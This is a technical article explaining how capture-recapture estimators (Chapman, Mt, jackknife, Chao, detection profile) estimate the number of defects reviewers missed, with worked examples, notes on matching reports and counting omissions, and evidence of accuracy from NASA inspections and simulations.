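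In the first of two steps, a rule-based filter calculates six measures of similarity for each pair of reports, including whether they point to overlapping lines of code, whether their descriptions have similar meanings and whether they mention the same rare names. A pair goes to the second step if any one measure is high enough. The threshold for overlapping lines is only 2%, because the filter should let through every pair that might match. The filter kept 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67 matches.

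In the second step, a language model compares the reports in each remaining pair. It counts them as matching if a single fix would resolve both, or if one defect is part of the other. Across five runs, on average, 98.8% of the pairs it matched were true matches (precision), and it found 97.6% of the true matches (recall). All the errors involved three pairs where it was debatable whether one fix would resolve both reports.

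Errors this small hardly affect a two-reviewer estimate. With 67 true matches, the method would report about 66, which raises the estimated total by around 1%. The test may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, since the researchers had partly tuned one of the filter's thresholds on the same three projects. Even so, having only a few shared defects creates much more uncertainty than the matching errors do.

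A more serious problem arises with more than two reviewers. The accuracy figures are for separate pairs of reports, but a row of the detection table can contain reports from many reviewers, and two reports that match a third don't always match each other. Suppose A reports that the connection code is unfinished, B reports that it has no retry, and C reports that it still contains the old password. A's report could match both of the others because each describes part of the same problem, although B and C found different things. When Paina and colleagues merged the results of repeated runs, they put all reports linked by a chain of matches into one group. Under that rule, A, B and C would appear to have found the same defect.

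One wrong match can therefore change several entries. In the detection table above, merging the missing retry with the old password would turn two defects, each found by one reviewer, into one defect found by two. This makes the review look more complete. With more reviewers, the merged rows can be longer and the effect larger. A person should check any group in which some reports don't match one another directly.

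Paina and colleagues used a stricter rule to remove duplicates from their reference defects. Two records counted as duplicates only if they described the same underlying flaw, and it wasn't enough for one to contain the other. The instructions also included a warning that two different defects can be in the same function and have identical code excerpts. This rule suits a detection table better because each row should represent a defect that a reviewer can find or miss separately.

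Either rule works only if the reports contain enough detail. PROBE's method needs a description, the relevant lines and a code excerpt, and PROBE also used each report's suggested fix when merging repeated runs. Reviewers should also say what triggers the defect and what happens as a result. For example, "dates move back a day for customers east of London" can be checked against another report, whereas "problem with dates" could match almost any date defect.

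### What counts as one omission

An incorrect line of code has a location and usually a fairly definite repair size, but an omission may have neither. One reviewer might write that the billing data is missing, another might list the five billing tables that were never moved, and a third might count the missing columns. All three are right, but their reports would produce different numbers of rows in the table.

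The choice can matter more than any of the matching errors PROBE measured. Suppose one of the defects on A's and B's lists is the missing billing data, and the moderator has to decide whether to count it as one omission or as five missing tables:

| Who found the billing omission, and how it counts | A's list | B's list | On both | Estimated total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
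| Either case, as one omission | 12 | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Both found it, as five tables | 16 | 14 | 10 | 22.4 | 2.4 |
| Only A found it, as five tables | 16 | 10 | 6 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

Splitting the omission changes how thorough the review looks, even though neither reviewer has noticed anything new. If both reviewers found the omission, splitting it adds four defects to the overlap and makes the review look more thorough. If only A found it, splitting it adds four defects that B missed and makes the review look less thorough. Splitting also changes what the estimate means, since "four still missing" could refer to four whole features or four tables.

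The formula treats each row as a separate chance for the reviewers to find something. Five missing billing tables should be one row if anyone who notices one will notice them all, but separate rows if a reviewer could easily notice four and overlook the fifth. The "single fix" test is less useful here because people can describe a fix as broadly as they want. For example, "write the missing tests" would repair every missing test at once.

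A broad report can also match several narrow ones. If A writes that error handling is incomplete and B lists three errors that the program doesn't handle, the overlap is one defect counted from A's list and three counted from B's. This works in PROBE, which counts matched reports and matched reference defects separately, but the capture-recapture formula uses a single number for the overlap. It is fairest to check A's notes and credit A only with the cases they identify. A general complaint that wouldn't tell the author what to add shouldn't count as finding all three.

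These problems are easier to avoid before the review starts. If the agent's task came with a list of requirements, the organiser can number them and ask reviewers to report each missing item under its number. Paina and colleagues also had a useful rule for reference defects whose later fix only added code: the record had to say what was missing, where it belonged and what went wrong without it. "No check for an empty order before payment" is much easier to match than a reference to the line where the payment starts, which may look correct.

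Some decisions will remain doubtful. The moderator should mark them in the table and calculate the estimate both ways. If both estimates lead to the same choice about whether to hold another review, the moderator can leave the doubtful decisions unresolved. Otherwise, it is worth asking the two reviewers what they meant, once their original notes are on record.

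## Choosing an estimator and computing it

A pocket calculator is enough to compute an estimate from a finished detection table. Choosing the formula is harder, because different formulas can give very different estimates from the same table.

To compare them, suppose three more reviewers, C, D and E, read the document that A and B inspected in the first section. A found 12 defects, B 10, C 9, D 7 and E 5. Their lists have 43 entries in total but describe only 20 distinct defects:

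| Number of reviewers who found the defect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of defects | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

In the literature, these counts are called f1 to f5, so f1 is 8 and f2 is 5. Below, *k* is the number of reviewers (here 5) and *d* is the number of distinct defects found (here 20).

A and B found 16 defects, and their lists gave an estimated total of 20. C, D and E have now found another four, each on only one list. If the first estimate was right, no defects remain, but all the estimators below except one poorly fitting curve give a total above 20.

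### Four models of detection

A model is a set of assumptions about detection probabilities, and an estimator is a formula based on it. Briand and colleagues consider four models from ecology suitable for inspections:

| Model | What varies | Chance that reviewer *i* finds defect *j* |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | Nothing | *p* |
| Mt | Reviewers | *pᵢ* |
| Mh | Defects | *pⱼ* |
| Mth | Reviewers and defects | *pᵢ* × *pⱼ* |

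The *t* stands for time, because in ecology the samples are trapping days. Traps catch fewer small mammals when it rains, because the animals are less active. A weak reviewer corresponds to a rainy day. The *h* stands for heterogeneity. Older animals move around less and so enter fewer traps, much as some defects are noticed by fewer reviewers.

Mth, which sounds the most realistic, multiplies the two probabilities, so a reviewer who is twice as good as another at finding one defect must be twice as good at finding every defect. It can't describe a security specialist who always notices an old password in the code but rarely notices a missing table, so it doesn't solve the problem of reviewers with separate assignments.

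Ecologists also model animals that learn to seek or avoid traps. Briand and colleagues leave these models out because the models' estimators depend on the order of the samples, and parallel inspections have no order.

### Treating all defects alike

Under M0, every reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding any given defect. If the document has *N* defects, the 43 entries give *p* = 43 / (5 × *N*). All five reviewers miss a given defect with probability (1 − *p*)⁵, so together they should find *N* × [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵] distinct defects. The estimate is the *N* that makes this equal to 20, the number of distinct defects they found.

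We can find *N* by trial and error. With *N* = 22, *p* is 39.1% and the reviewers should find 20.2 defects, slightly more than the 20 they found. With *N* = 21.8 they should find 20.0, so the M0 estimate is about 22 defects, two of them undetected. A program that computes the full maximum likelihood estimate in whole numbers would give 21.

Mt gives each reviewer a separate probability, such as 12 / *N* for A. The equation becomes

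*N* × [1 − (1 − 12/*N*)(1 − 10/*N*)(1 − 9/*N*)(1 − 7/*N*)(1 − 5/*N*)] = 20

and the answer is 21.5. A found more than twice as many defects as E, but allowing for this changes the estimate by only 0.3. Briand and colleagues also found that M0 and Mt usually gave similar results on real inspections.

With two reviewers, the Mt equation simplifies to the Lincoln-Petersen formula. For small samples, Krebs recommends a corrected version called Chapman's estimator, which adds one to each list's length and to the overlap, then subtracts one from the result. It gave 19.4 for A and B, which C, D and E have now shown to be too low. It also gives an answer when the lists have nothing in common, but that answer is not much use. For lists of 12 and 10 it would be 142, and a single shared defect would reduce it to 70.5.

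To check whether equal detectability is plausible, we can compare the actual counts with those M0 predicts:

| Number of reviewers who found the defect | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected under M0 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Actual | unknown | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

There are more defects than expected at both ends and fewer in the middle, as would happen if some defects were easy to find and others hard. With only 20 defects, chance could also produce a difference this large. But reviewers have good reason to expect such variation in almost any document, so an estimator that allows for it is usually safer.

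### Why defects found only once matter

If A's list were left out, the table would lose only the defects that nobody else had found. Leaving out each reviewer in turn removes each of the eight f1 defects exactly once, so leaving out one reviewer lowers the count by 8 / 5 = 1.6 defects on average. Four reviewers would therefore have found 18.4 defects on average, and the fifth raised this to 20.

The fifth reviewer was still finding new defects, so a sixth would probably find some too. Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove that if the reviewers are interchangeable, one more will find at most f1 / *k* new defects on average, which is 1.6 here. A reviewer with a different method or specialty could find more.

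A defect that all five reviewers found is easy to find, so it gives little information about the defects they missed. The missed defects are probably more like those that only one reviewer found, which would also have been missed if that reviewer had been absent. The main estimators for Mh therefore rely mostly on f1 and use f2 to gauge how quickly the counts are falling.

### The jackknife

The jackknife, which Burnham and Overton proposed for animal populations in 1978, asks how many defects the reviewers would find if there were infinitely many of them. The first-order version assumes that the number of undetected defects is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. Five reviewers then miss *a* / 5 defects and four miss *a* / 4, for some number *a*. We know that the difference is 1.6, so *a* is 32 and five reviewers miss 6.4. The general formula is

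*N* = *d* + f1 × (*k* − 1) / *k*

or 20 + 8 × 4/5 = 26.4.

The second-order version adds a term in 1 / *k*², which lets the number of undetected defects fall in a more complicated way. It also needs to know how many defects three reviewers would find. Leaving out a pair of reviewers removes the defects that only one of them found and those that only the two of them found. Averaged over all ten pairs, this costs 8 × 2/5 + 5 × 1/10 = 3.7 defects, so three reviewers find 16.3. The averages of 16.3, 18.4 and 20 then determine the total:

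*N* = *d* + f1 × (2*k* − 3) / *k* − f2 × (*k* − 2)² / (*k* × (*k* − 1))

In the example, this is 20 + 11.2 − 2.25, or about 29. The third-order version gives about 30.

Higher orders correct for more of the undetected defects, but they multiply f1 by larger numbers, which makes them more sensitive to chance. Burnham and Overton start with the first order and move up only if the next order changes the estimate by a statistically significant amount. Here the second order adds 2.55, with a standard error of about 1.9, so by their test the estimate stays at the first-order value of 26.4.

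The jackknife estimate also has an upper limit. Since f1 can't be larger than *d*, the first-order estimate for five reviewers can't exceed 1.8 times the number of defects found, even if the lists have nothing in common. It is therefore too low whenever the reviewers found less than about 56% of the defects. With two reviewers, it is too low whenever they found less than two-thirds.

### Chao's estimator

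Anne Chao's 1987 estimator for Mh starts with the counts we would expect if all defects were equally easy to find:

- f0 = *N* × (1 − *p*)^*k*, the defects that nobody found
- f1 = *N* × *k* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 1)
- f2 = *N* × [*k* × (*k* − 1) / 2] × *p*² × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − 2)

If we square the second expression and divide it by the third, *p*² cancels, and what remains is f0 multiplied by 2*k* / (*k* − 1). Rearranging gives the number of undetected defects in terms of f1 and f2 alone:

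f0 = [(*k* − 1) / *k*] × f1² / (2 × f2)

When some defects are harder to find than others, the expected f0 is at least this large, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The formula therefore gives a lower bound on the number of undetected defects, apart from chance variation in f1 and f2. In the example, it gives 4/5 × 64/10 = 5.1 undetected defects, for a total of 25.1.

The basic form leaves out the factor (*k* − 1) / *k* and gives 26.4. Leaving it out raises the estimated number of undetected defects by a quarter with five reviewers, but would hardly matter with 50. The result matches the first-order jackknife here only because f1 / (2 × f2) happens to equal 4/5.

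A small-sample correction replaces f1² with f1 × (f1 − 1), and f2 with f2 + 1. The total is then 24.7 without the factor and 23.7 with it. This version also works when f2 is zero, where the other forms would divide by zero.

Chao's estimator can change a great deal if the moderator makes one matching mistake:

| Matching decision | *d* | f1 | f2 | First-order jackknife | Second-order jackknife | Chao with the factor |
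|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 | 8 | 5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 25.1 |
| Two defects found once are really one | 19 | 6 | 6 | 23.8 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| One defect found twice is really two | 21 | 10 | 4 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 31.0 |

Chao's estimate of the undetected defects ranges from 2.4 to 10, because each mistake moves f1 and f2 in opposite directions and the formula squares f1 and divides by f2. The first-order jackknife estimate varies less, from 4.8 to 8, because it only multiplies f1 by a constant.

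### Allowing both reviewers and defects to vary

Chao and two colleagues published an estimator for Mth in 1992. It starts with the share of entries that describe defects only one reviewer found, which is 8 / 43, or 19%. If a similar reviewer now reported a defect, it would have roughly an 81% chance (35 / 43) of already being in the table. Dividing the 20 known defects by 35 / 43 gives a first estimate of 24.6.

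The next step is to estimate heterogeneity from how often entries match. There are 1,450 ways to pair entries from different reviewers' lists, counting each pair in both directions, and in 78 of them (5.4%) the two entries describe the same defect. That is 32% more than the 4.1% we would expect from 24.6 defects that were equally easy to find. The estimator multiplies this excess (0.32) by 8 / 0.81 and adds the result, about 3.2, for a total of 27.7.

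The Mth formula uses more of the table than the others do, but it also has more possible sources of error. Briand and colleagues report that in biologists' simulations, Mth was worth using only when heterogeneity was severe or data were plentiful. A typical inspection has fewer than 100 defects and fewer than ten reviewers, so its data are not plentiful.

### The detection profile method

*A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) describes Claes Wohlin and Per Runeson's proposal to fit a curve instead. Their detection profile method first sorts the defects from most to least often found and gives each a position, *x*. In the example, the defect found by all five reviewers is at position 1, the two found by four reviewers are at positions 2 and 3, and the eight found by only one reviewer each are at positions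 13 to 20.

The next step is to fit a falling exponential curve to the number of reviewers at each position. A spreadsheet can do this by fitting a straight line to the logarithms. Here the curve is 4.85 × e^(−0.092*x*). The estimated total is the last position where the curve is at least 0.5. The curve is 0.53 at position 24 and 0.49 at position 25, so the estimate is 24.

The method is easy to explain with a graph, and it doesn't need a detection probability for each reviewer or defect. But it assumes that enough reviewers would reveal every defect and that the counts continue along the same curve. Neither the exponential curve nor the 0.5 cut-off follows from how people find defects.

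The exponential curve can fail badly when no defect was found only once. In one of Briand, El Emam and Freimut's examples, reviewers had found 13 of a document's 15 defects, each at least twice, which suggested that few remained. But the fitted curve fell so slowly that it reached 0.5 only at about position 28. They therefore recommend the exponential curve only if f1 ≥ f2 ≥ f3 and so on, and otherwise use a straight line. Our counts of 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 pass this test. A straight line would have given a total of 19, fewer than the 20 defects already known.

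They also suggest using the chosen curve if it explains at least 80% of the variation in the counts and the fit is statistically significant, and using the jackknife otherwise. In the example, the exponential explains about 91%, so the rule would select the curve's estimate of 24. They chose the rule because it avoided extreme errors in their data, which came from inspections of only two NASA documents in two versions each.

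### Why the estimates differ

Each method used the same 20 defects:

| Method | Estimated total | Estimated still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mt | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| M0 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Chao, small-sample form with the factor | 23.7 | 3.7 |
| Detection profile method | 24 | 4 |
| Chao, small-sample form without the factor | 24.7 | 4.7 |
| Chao with the factor | 25.1 | 5.1 |
| Chao, basic form | 26.4 | 6.4 |
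| First-order jackknife | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Chao's estimator for Mth | 27.7 | 7.7 |
| Second-order jackknife | 29.0 | 9.0 |

Depending on the method, the reviewers found an estimated 69% to 93% of the defects. Mt and M0 give the lowest estimates of the total because they use the easy defects as evidence about the hard ones. When four or five reviewers find the same few defects, the estimated average detection probability rises, which makes it less likely under these models that all five missed a defect. The jackknife and Chao's estimator for Mh don't depend on how many reviewers found the easy defects. Both would give the same estimate if only three reviewers had found the defect that all five found.

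The Mh estimates differ because each method extrapolates differently. Chao's formula with the factor estimates the smallest number of undetected defects consistent with f1 and f2. The second-order jackknife continues a trend and may overestimate the total. An organiser can report 25 as a cautious minimum and 29 as a plausible higher figure. Averaging all ten rows would make no sense, because several are versions of the same method and the first two depend on an assumption that is probably false.

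### Confidence intervals

An estimate of 26.4 would have been different if the reviewers had happened to notice a slightly different set of defects. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges should contain the true total in 95% of repeated inspections. The percentage that actually contain it is called coverage, and it can be much lower than 95% if the model is wrong.

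The simplest interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. For Chao's basic form, the squared standard error is approximately

f2 × (*r*² / 2 + *r*³ + *r*⁴ / 4), where *r* = f1 / f2

With *r* = 1.6, the standard error is 5.9 and the interval runs from about 15 to 38. The lower end can't be right, because the reviewers have already found 20 defects.

A log-normal interval avoids this by working with the logarithm of the number of undetected defects. Let *u* be that number and *s* its standard error. First calculate

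*C* = exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + *s*² / *u*²))

Then divide *u* by *C* for the lower end and multiply it by *C* for the upper end, adding *d* each time. Here *u* is 6.4 and *C* is about 4.67, so the interval runs from 20 + 1.4 to 20 + 29.9, or roughly 21 to 50. The same method gives these intervals for the other estimators:

| Estimator | Estimated total | 95% log-normal interval |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | 21.8 | 20 to 28 |
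| First-order jackknife | 26.4 | 22 to 37 |
| Chao, basic form | 26.4 | 21 to 50 |
| Second-order jackknife | 29.0 | 23 to 45 |

The M0 interval is the narrowest, but that is no reason to prefer it. It accounts for chance variation on the assumption that the M0 model is right. That model does not allow for some defects being much harder to find than others, so the interval excludes the second-order jackknife's estimate.

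In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) were the first to evaluate log-normal intervals on inspection data, using two experiments. They identified when the intervals could be trusted, so the nominal 95% coverage shouldn't be assumed for every inspection. They also examined the orders of the jackknife, which only one earlier study had compared.

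Another approach is to base the interval on the results of past inspections. Padberg (2002), in *Defect Content Estimation for Inspections*, did this with a database of 16 NASA inspections because he considered the existing estimates far too unreliable. Such an interval can account for errors that a model ignores, but only if the new inspection resembles the past ones.

### Why the table can't settle the total

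Omissions that no reviewer could notice never enter the table, so they don't affect any estimate or interval above, however many there are. Counting only the catchable population is reasonable in a fish survey, but the person accepting the work still has to deal with those omissions.

The problem remains even if every defect could be found. Four of the eight defects found once might belong to a group of 20 hard ones, where a reviewer has a 5% chance of finding any given defect, or to a group of 83 harder ones, where the chance is 1%. In either case, the reviewers would find about four of the group once and almost none more than once. But they would miss about 15 in the first case and 79 in the second, and a table of 20 defects isn't enough to tell which case is right.

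Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that even very large samples may not solve this problem, because reasonable models can predict practically identical observations from populations of very different sizes. A quantity is non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't determine it.

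A year later, Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gave numerical examples. One of them has five trapping occasions, which correspond to five reviewers. Link compared two smooth distributions of detection probability, both with many hard-to-catch animals. For every 100 animals caught at least once, the two distributions lead to almost exactly the same counts:

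| | Caught once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times | Never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-normal distribution | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 9.5 | 83 |
| Beta distribution | 38.1 | 23.1 | 16.6 | 12.7 | 9.5 | 156 |

One population has 183 animals and the other 256, but only an enormous sample could reveal the difference in the observed counts. From these counts, Chao's estimator with the factor gives 125 and the second-order jackknife gives 143, both far too low for either population.

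The difficulty can arise even when no animal is almost impossible to catch. In another of Link's examples, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six attempts, yet two different distributions produce identical expected counts. They imply 22 and 15 uncaught animals for every 100 caught. The difficulty can remain with more samples. A third example has two distributions that match for any number of samples up to nine. With nine, they imply 11 and 19 uncaught animals for every 100 caught.

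Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied with a criterion for when the total can be identified within a particular family of distributions. Link responded that the problem arises across such families, as Mao (2008) summarises in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*. Both points can be true, because the counts would identify the total if we knew that the detection probabilities followed a beta distribution, but a reviewer has no way of knowing that they do.

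Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, explain the problem in terms of missing data. The detection table shows how the known defects are distributed among the possible patterns, such as "found by A and C only", but not what share of all defects nobody found. To estimate the total, we have to assume how that share is related to the distribution of known defects, which they call the identifying assumption. A model's fit to the table tests only its description of the known defects, so two models can fit equally well and still give very different totals.

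A hypothetical example from Chang and Zhang shows how much the assumption can matter. Three reviewers pick out acceptable papers from 1,000 submissions, and an expert confirms 120 of their choices. Of these 120, each reviewer found 30 that both others missed, each pair found 6 that the third missed, and all three found 12. Among the papers the third reviewer found, the odds ratio α between the other two, as defined in the previous section, is 10. A standard assumption in log-linear models is that α is also 10 among the papers the third reviewer missed. That would mean all three missed 1,500 acceptable papers, which is impossible because there are only 800 other submissions. If α is 1 among the papers the third reviewer missed, all three missed 150.

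Chang and Zhang make the weaker assumption that α is at least 1. This means that, among the papers the third reviewer missed, if one reviewer finds a paper, the other is no less likely to find it. The assumption gives only a minimum of 150 missed papers, as does Chao's estimator with the factor. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, reach a similar conclusion for Mh. If nothing is known about the distribution of detection probabilities, a standard estimate of the undetected share approaches a lower bound as the data increase.

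Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if no identifying assumption can be justified. For an inspection, a minimum is often still useful, because if the minimum is unacceptable, the organiser doesn't need the exact total. But the minimum assumes that α is at least 1. Giving reviewers separate assignments can make α less than 1, and then the true number of undetected defects may be smaller than the minimum.

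### Which estimator to use

The choice depends mainly on how many reviewers there are and how much the defects differ:

| Reviewers | Defects of similar difficulty | Defects of very different difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Chapman | Chapman, as a rough minimum |
| Three | Mt | Chao with the factor as a minimum, plus the first-order jackknife |
| Four or five | Mt, checked against the jackknife | Jackknife, with Chao as a minimum |
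| Six or more | Mt, checked against the jackknife | Jackknife, plus Mth if there are many defects |

With two reviewers, the table contains no evidence about heterogeneity. Chao's formula with the factor becomes (f1 / 2)² / f2, which equals the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of undetected defects when the two lists are equally long. For A and B, the estimated total is 20.2. Briand and colleagues advise against using capture-recapture with fewer than four inspectors unless it has already worked in the same setting, although they mention a study in which three were enough for some models. For four or five inspectors, they recommend the jackknife. Ecologists' rule of thumb is at least five samples, preferably seven or ten.

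The left column will rarely apply. It might suit a check for one narrow kind of error, such as misspelled names in a list, where every item needs the same kind of attention. A document with both wrong statements and omissions belongs in the right column even if M0 fits the counts well, because a good fit to a small table doesn't rule out a group of defects that are much harder to find. Huggins (2001), in *A note on the difficulties associated with the analysis of capture-recapture experiments*, wrote that nobody had proved any method for unequal detection probabilities to be unbiased in all circumstances, and that in simulations such methods tended to do well in some cases and poorly in others.

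It is best to choose the main estimator before seeing the results, since an organiser who wants to finish could otherwise pick the estimate of 21.5, and one who wants another review could pick 29. It also helps to report a second estimator, because some formulas fail on certain tables, and a large gap between two reasonable estimates is a warning that the estimated number of undetected defects depends heavily on what the organiser assumes about the ones that are hard to find.

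## How accurate the estimates have been on human inspections

To test an estimator, researchers need a document whose defects they already know. Several reviewers inspect it separately. The researchers then make a detection table from the reports and compare the estimated total with the true one. The usual measure is relative error, the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total. An estimate of 24 for a document with 30 defects has a relative error of −20%.

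A single inspection by six people can provide many tests, because there are 15 ways to choose two reviewers from six and 20 ways to choose three. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) made an estimate for every possible combination. This requires no extra inspections, but the results aren't independent. Reviewers 1, 2 and 3 share two of their three defect lists with reviewers 1, 2 and 4, so 200 such estimates contain much less information than estimates from 200 separate inspections.

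### Eight inspections at NASA

The inspections came from experiments on reading techniques at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Software professionals with varying experience read requirements documents alone, in their usual way, and held no meetings. The experimenters reworded some sentences between the first experiment and the second, so Briand and colleagues counted the two versions of each document separately:

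| Document | Pages | Known defects | Reviewers, first experiment | Reviewers, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 17 | 29 | 6 | 8 |
| Parking garage | 16 | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| Satellite ground software A | 27 | 18, later 15 | 6 | 7 |
| Satellite ground software B | 27 | 15 | 6 | 6 |

The defects were real mistakes, which makes the data more realistic than data from an inspection of invented defects. Those in the first two documents arose during writing, and later stages of development revealed those in the satellite documents. A defect is on the list only if somebody eventually noticed it, so the true totals may be higher than the table shows, and the true errors in the estimates may have been larger than the measured ones.

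Briand and colleagues compared six estimators and treated a median error of more than 20% in either direction as too large for practical use, a limit they admit is somewhat subjective. With two or three reviewers, three of the estimators had these median relative errors:

| Estimator | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| M0, maximum likelihood | −36% | −28% |
| Mt, maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
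| Mh, jackknife | −52% | −28% |

Chao's estimators for Mh and Mth had median errors closer to zero but sometimes gave absurd totals, including one estimate from three reviewers that was 15 times the true number. The 1997 paper therefore concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers, and that the underestimation can be substantial. With four or more reviewers, the models that allow for heterogeneity had median errors between 5% and 16%.

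The journal version, published three years later, reached the same conclusion. It tested the differences between the models more carefully, but it used the same eight inspections, so it doesn't independently confirm the first result. With four reviewers, the jackknife's errors were significantly smaller than those of M0. Allowing for differences between reviewers as well brought no significant further improvement. This may be because NASA's reviewers were all experienced, and Briand and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for a mixture of experts and beginners.

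They recommended the jackknife partly because it was dependable. With four or more reviewers, it always gave an estimate, while Chao's estimator for Mh failed about 4% of the time because no defect had been found by exactly two people. That failure rate rose to about 20% when the document had fewer than 12 defects.

A median error of 10% refers to the total, but whoever accepts the work wants to know how many defects are left, and the percentage error in that number is larger. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the reviewers find 20, and the estimated total is 27. The total is 10% too low, but the estimated number left is 7 instead of 10, which is 30% too low. The same error in the total has a larger effect when reviewers find more of the defects. If they had found 25 and the estimate was still 27, the estimated number left would be 2 instead of 5, which is 60% too low.

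### How widely the estimates vary

The median also hides how far a single estimate can be from the truth, and an organiser has only one estimate. In their 1998 comparison with the detection profile method, Briand and colleagues used the four satellite inspections and reported both the median and the spread. The improved profile method in this table is the version that can also fit a straight line. The first number in each cell is the size of the median relative error, and the number in brackets is the width in percentage points of the range that contains the middle half of the estimates:

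| Reviewers | Mt | Jackknife | Chao (Mh) | Improved detection profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% (40) | 47% (64) | 0% (87) | 0% (60) |
| 3 | 27% (40) | 27% (67) | 13% (43) | 13% (47) |
| 4 | 20% (40) | 13% (43) | 7% (27) | 13% (53) |
| 5 | 13% (33) | 7% (20) | 7% (27) | 7% (47) |
| 6 | 7% (13) | 7% (20) | 7% (20) | 7% (13) |

In a document with 15 defects, one defect is about 7%, so the medians for five and six reviewers are about as good as they could be. The spread is a bigger problem, because with four reviewers the middle half of the jackknife's estimates spanned 43 percentage points, or six or seven defects.

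With two reviewers, Chao's estimator had a median error of zero because its low and high errors happened to balance. The middle half of its estimates spanned 87 points, the highest was about four times the true total, and 29% of the pairs gave no estimate. The zero median therefore doesn't help someone who has only one pair of reviewers.

The jackknife also produced some large overestimates. Its highest estimate was 13% too high with two reviewers but 87% too high with five. The maximum likelihood estimator for Mt never exceeded the true total by more than 20%, but its median was usually lower.

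The improved detection profile method was no better overall than the capture-recapture models. Briand and colleagues had more success with their rule for choosing between the fitted curve and the jackknife. With more than three reviewers, the rule had about the same median error as either method alone and avoided their extreme estimates. With two or three, it performed much like the jackknife. The rule still needed to be tested on documents other than those used to choose it.

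### Two reviewers and the decision to inspect again

A minimum of four reviewers is inconvenient, because many code inspections have only two. El-Emam and Laitenberger asked whether two might be enough if the organiser only needs to decide whether to inspect again. They used simulated inspections rather than human reviewers, with 30 defects in each document. They ran 1,000 inspections in each of 48 conditions, varying how hard the defects were to find and how good the reviewers were.

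Four of the conditions show what happens to Chapman's estimator as the defects get harder. In these, both reviewers were equally good. Each had a 45% chance of finding an easy defect and a 5% chance of finding a hard one:

| Easy defects | Hard defects | Expected number found by the pair | Median relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 21 | −3% |
| 20 | 10 | 15 | −33% |
| 10 | 20 | 9 | −57% |
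| 0 | 30 | 3 | −85% |

Chapman's median estimate was too low in 47 of the 48 conditions and exactly right in the other. It was within 20% of the true value in only 16. The simulation therefore agrees with the NASA results on accuracy. Some of the other estimators were worse. When one reviewer was much better than the other, Chao's estimator for Mth could have a median error of +520%. Several estimators, though never Chapman's, also failed whenever the two lists had no defects in common, which happened more than 90% of the time in the worst conditions.

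El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. Suppose a company wants its reviews to find at least 57% of the defects, which was the average for code inspections in a survey of the literature. If the reviewers find 20 of a document's 30 defects and the estimated total is 24, the review looks 83% complete when it is really 67% complete. Both figures are above 57%, so the company is right to accept the document.

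The estimate matters most when the review is near the limit. If the reviewers found 15 of the 30 defects, the company should inspect again, but any estimate below about 26 defects would lead it not to. A very poor review can also pass. In the condition with 10 easy and 20 hard defects, the pair typically finds about nine, and Chapman's estimator typically gives a total of about 13, so the review looks 69% complete when it has found only 30% of the defects.

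The study nevertheless concludes that Chapman's estimator gave relatively high decision accuracy and did better than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is the usual practice, according to the evidence El-Emam and Laitenberger cite. In a survey at Hewlett-Packard, over half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. But that policy is easy to beat, since it is wrong every time a review falls below the company's limit.

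I don't think the two studies contradict each other. The NASA results concern whether the estimate is close to the actual number of defects, while the simulation concerns whether the estimate falls on the correct side of a threshold.

Since Chapman's estimates are nearly always too low, most wrong decisions based on them will probably be to accept a document that needed more work. The organiser can take a high estimate from two reviewers' lists seriously, but a low one is weak evidence that few defects remain.

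### Why the estimates fall short

The usual explanation is heterogeneity, and the experiments allow several checks of whether this is right.

Briand and colleagues tested whether the underestimation shrinks when a document has more defects. They removed defects at random from the cash-machine and parking documents, leaving between 6 and 24. Large overestimates became rarer as the number of defects rose, but the median error hardly improved beyond 12 defects. This suggests that the underestimation did not come mainly from having too few defects. Heterogeneity would produce this pattern, because a random selection has roughly the same mixture of easy-to-find and hard-to-find defects whatever its size.

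Models that allow for heterogeneity should also underestimate less than those that don't, and with four or more reviewers they did. With two, however, the jackknife did worst of the three estimators in the first table of results, because the upper limit on its estimates, described in the previous section, is lowest with two reviewers.

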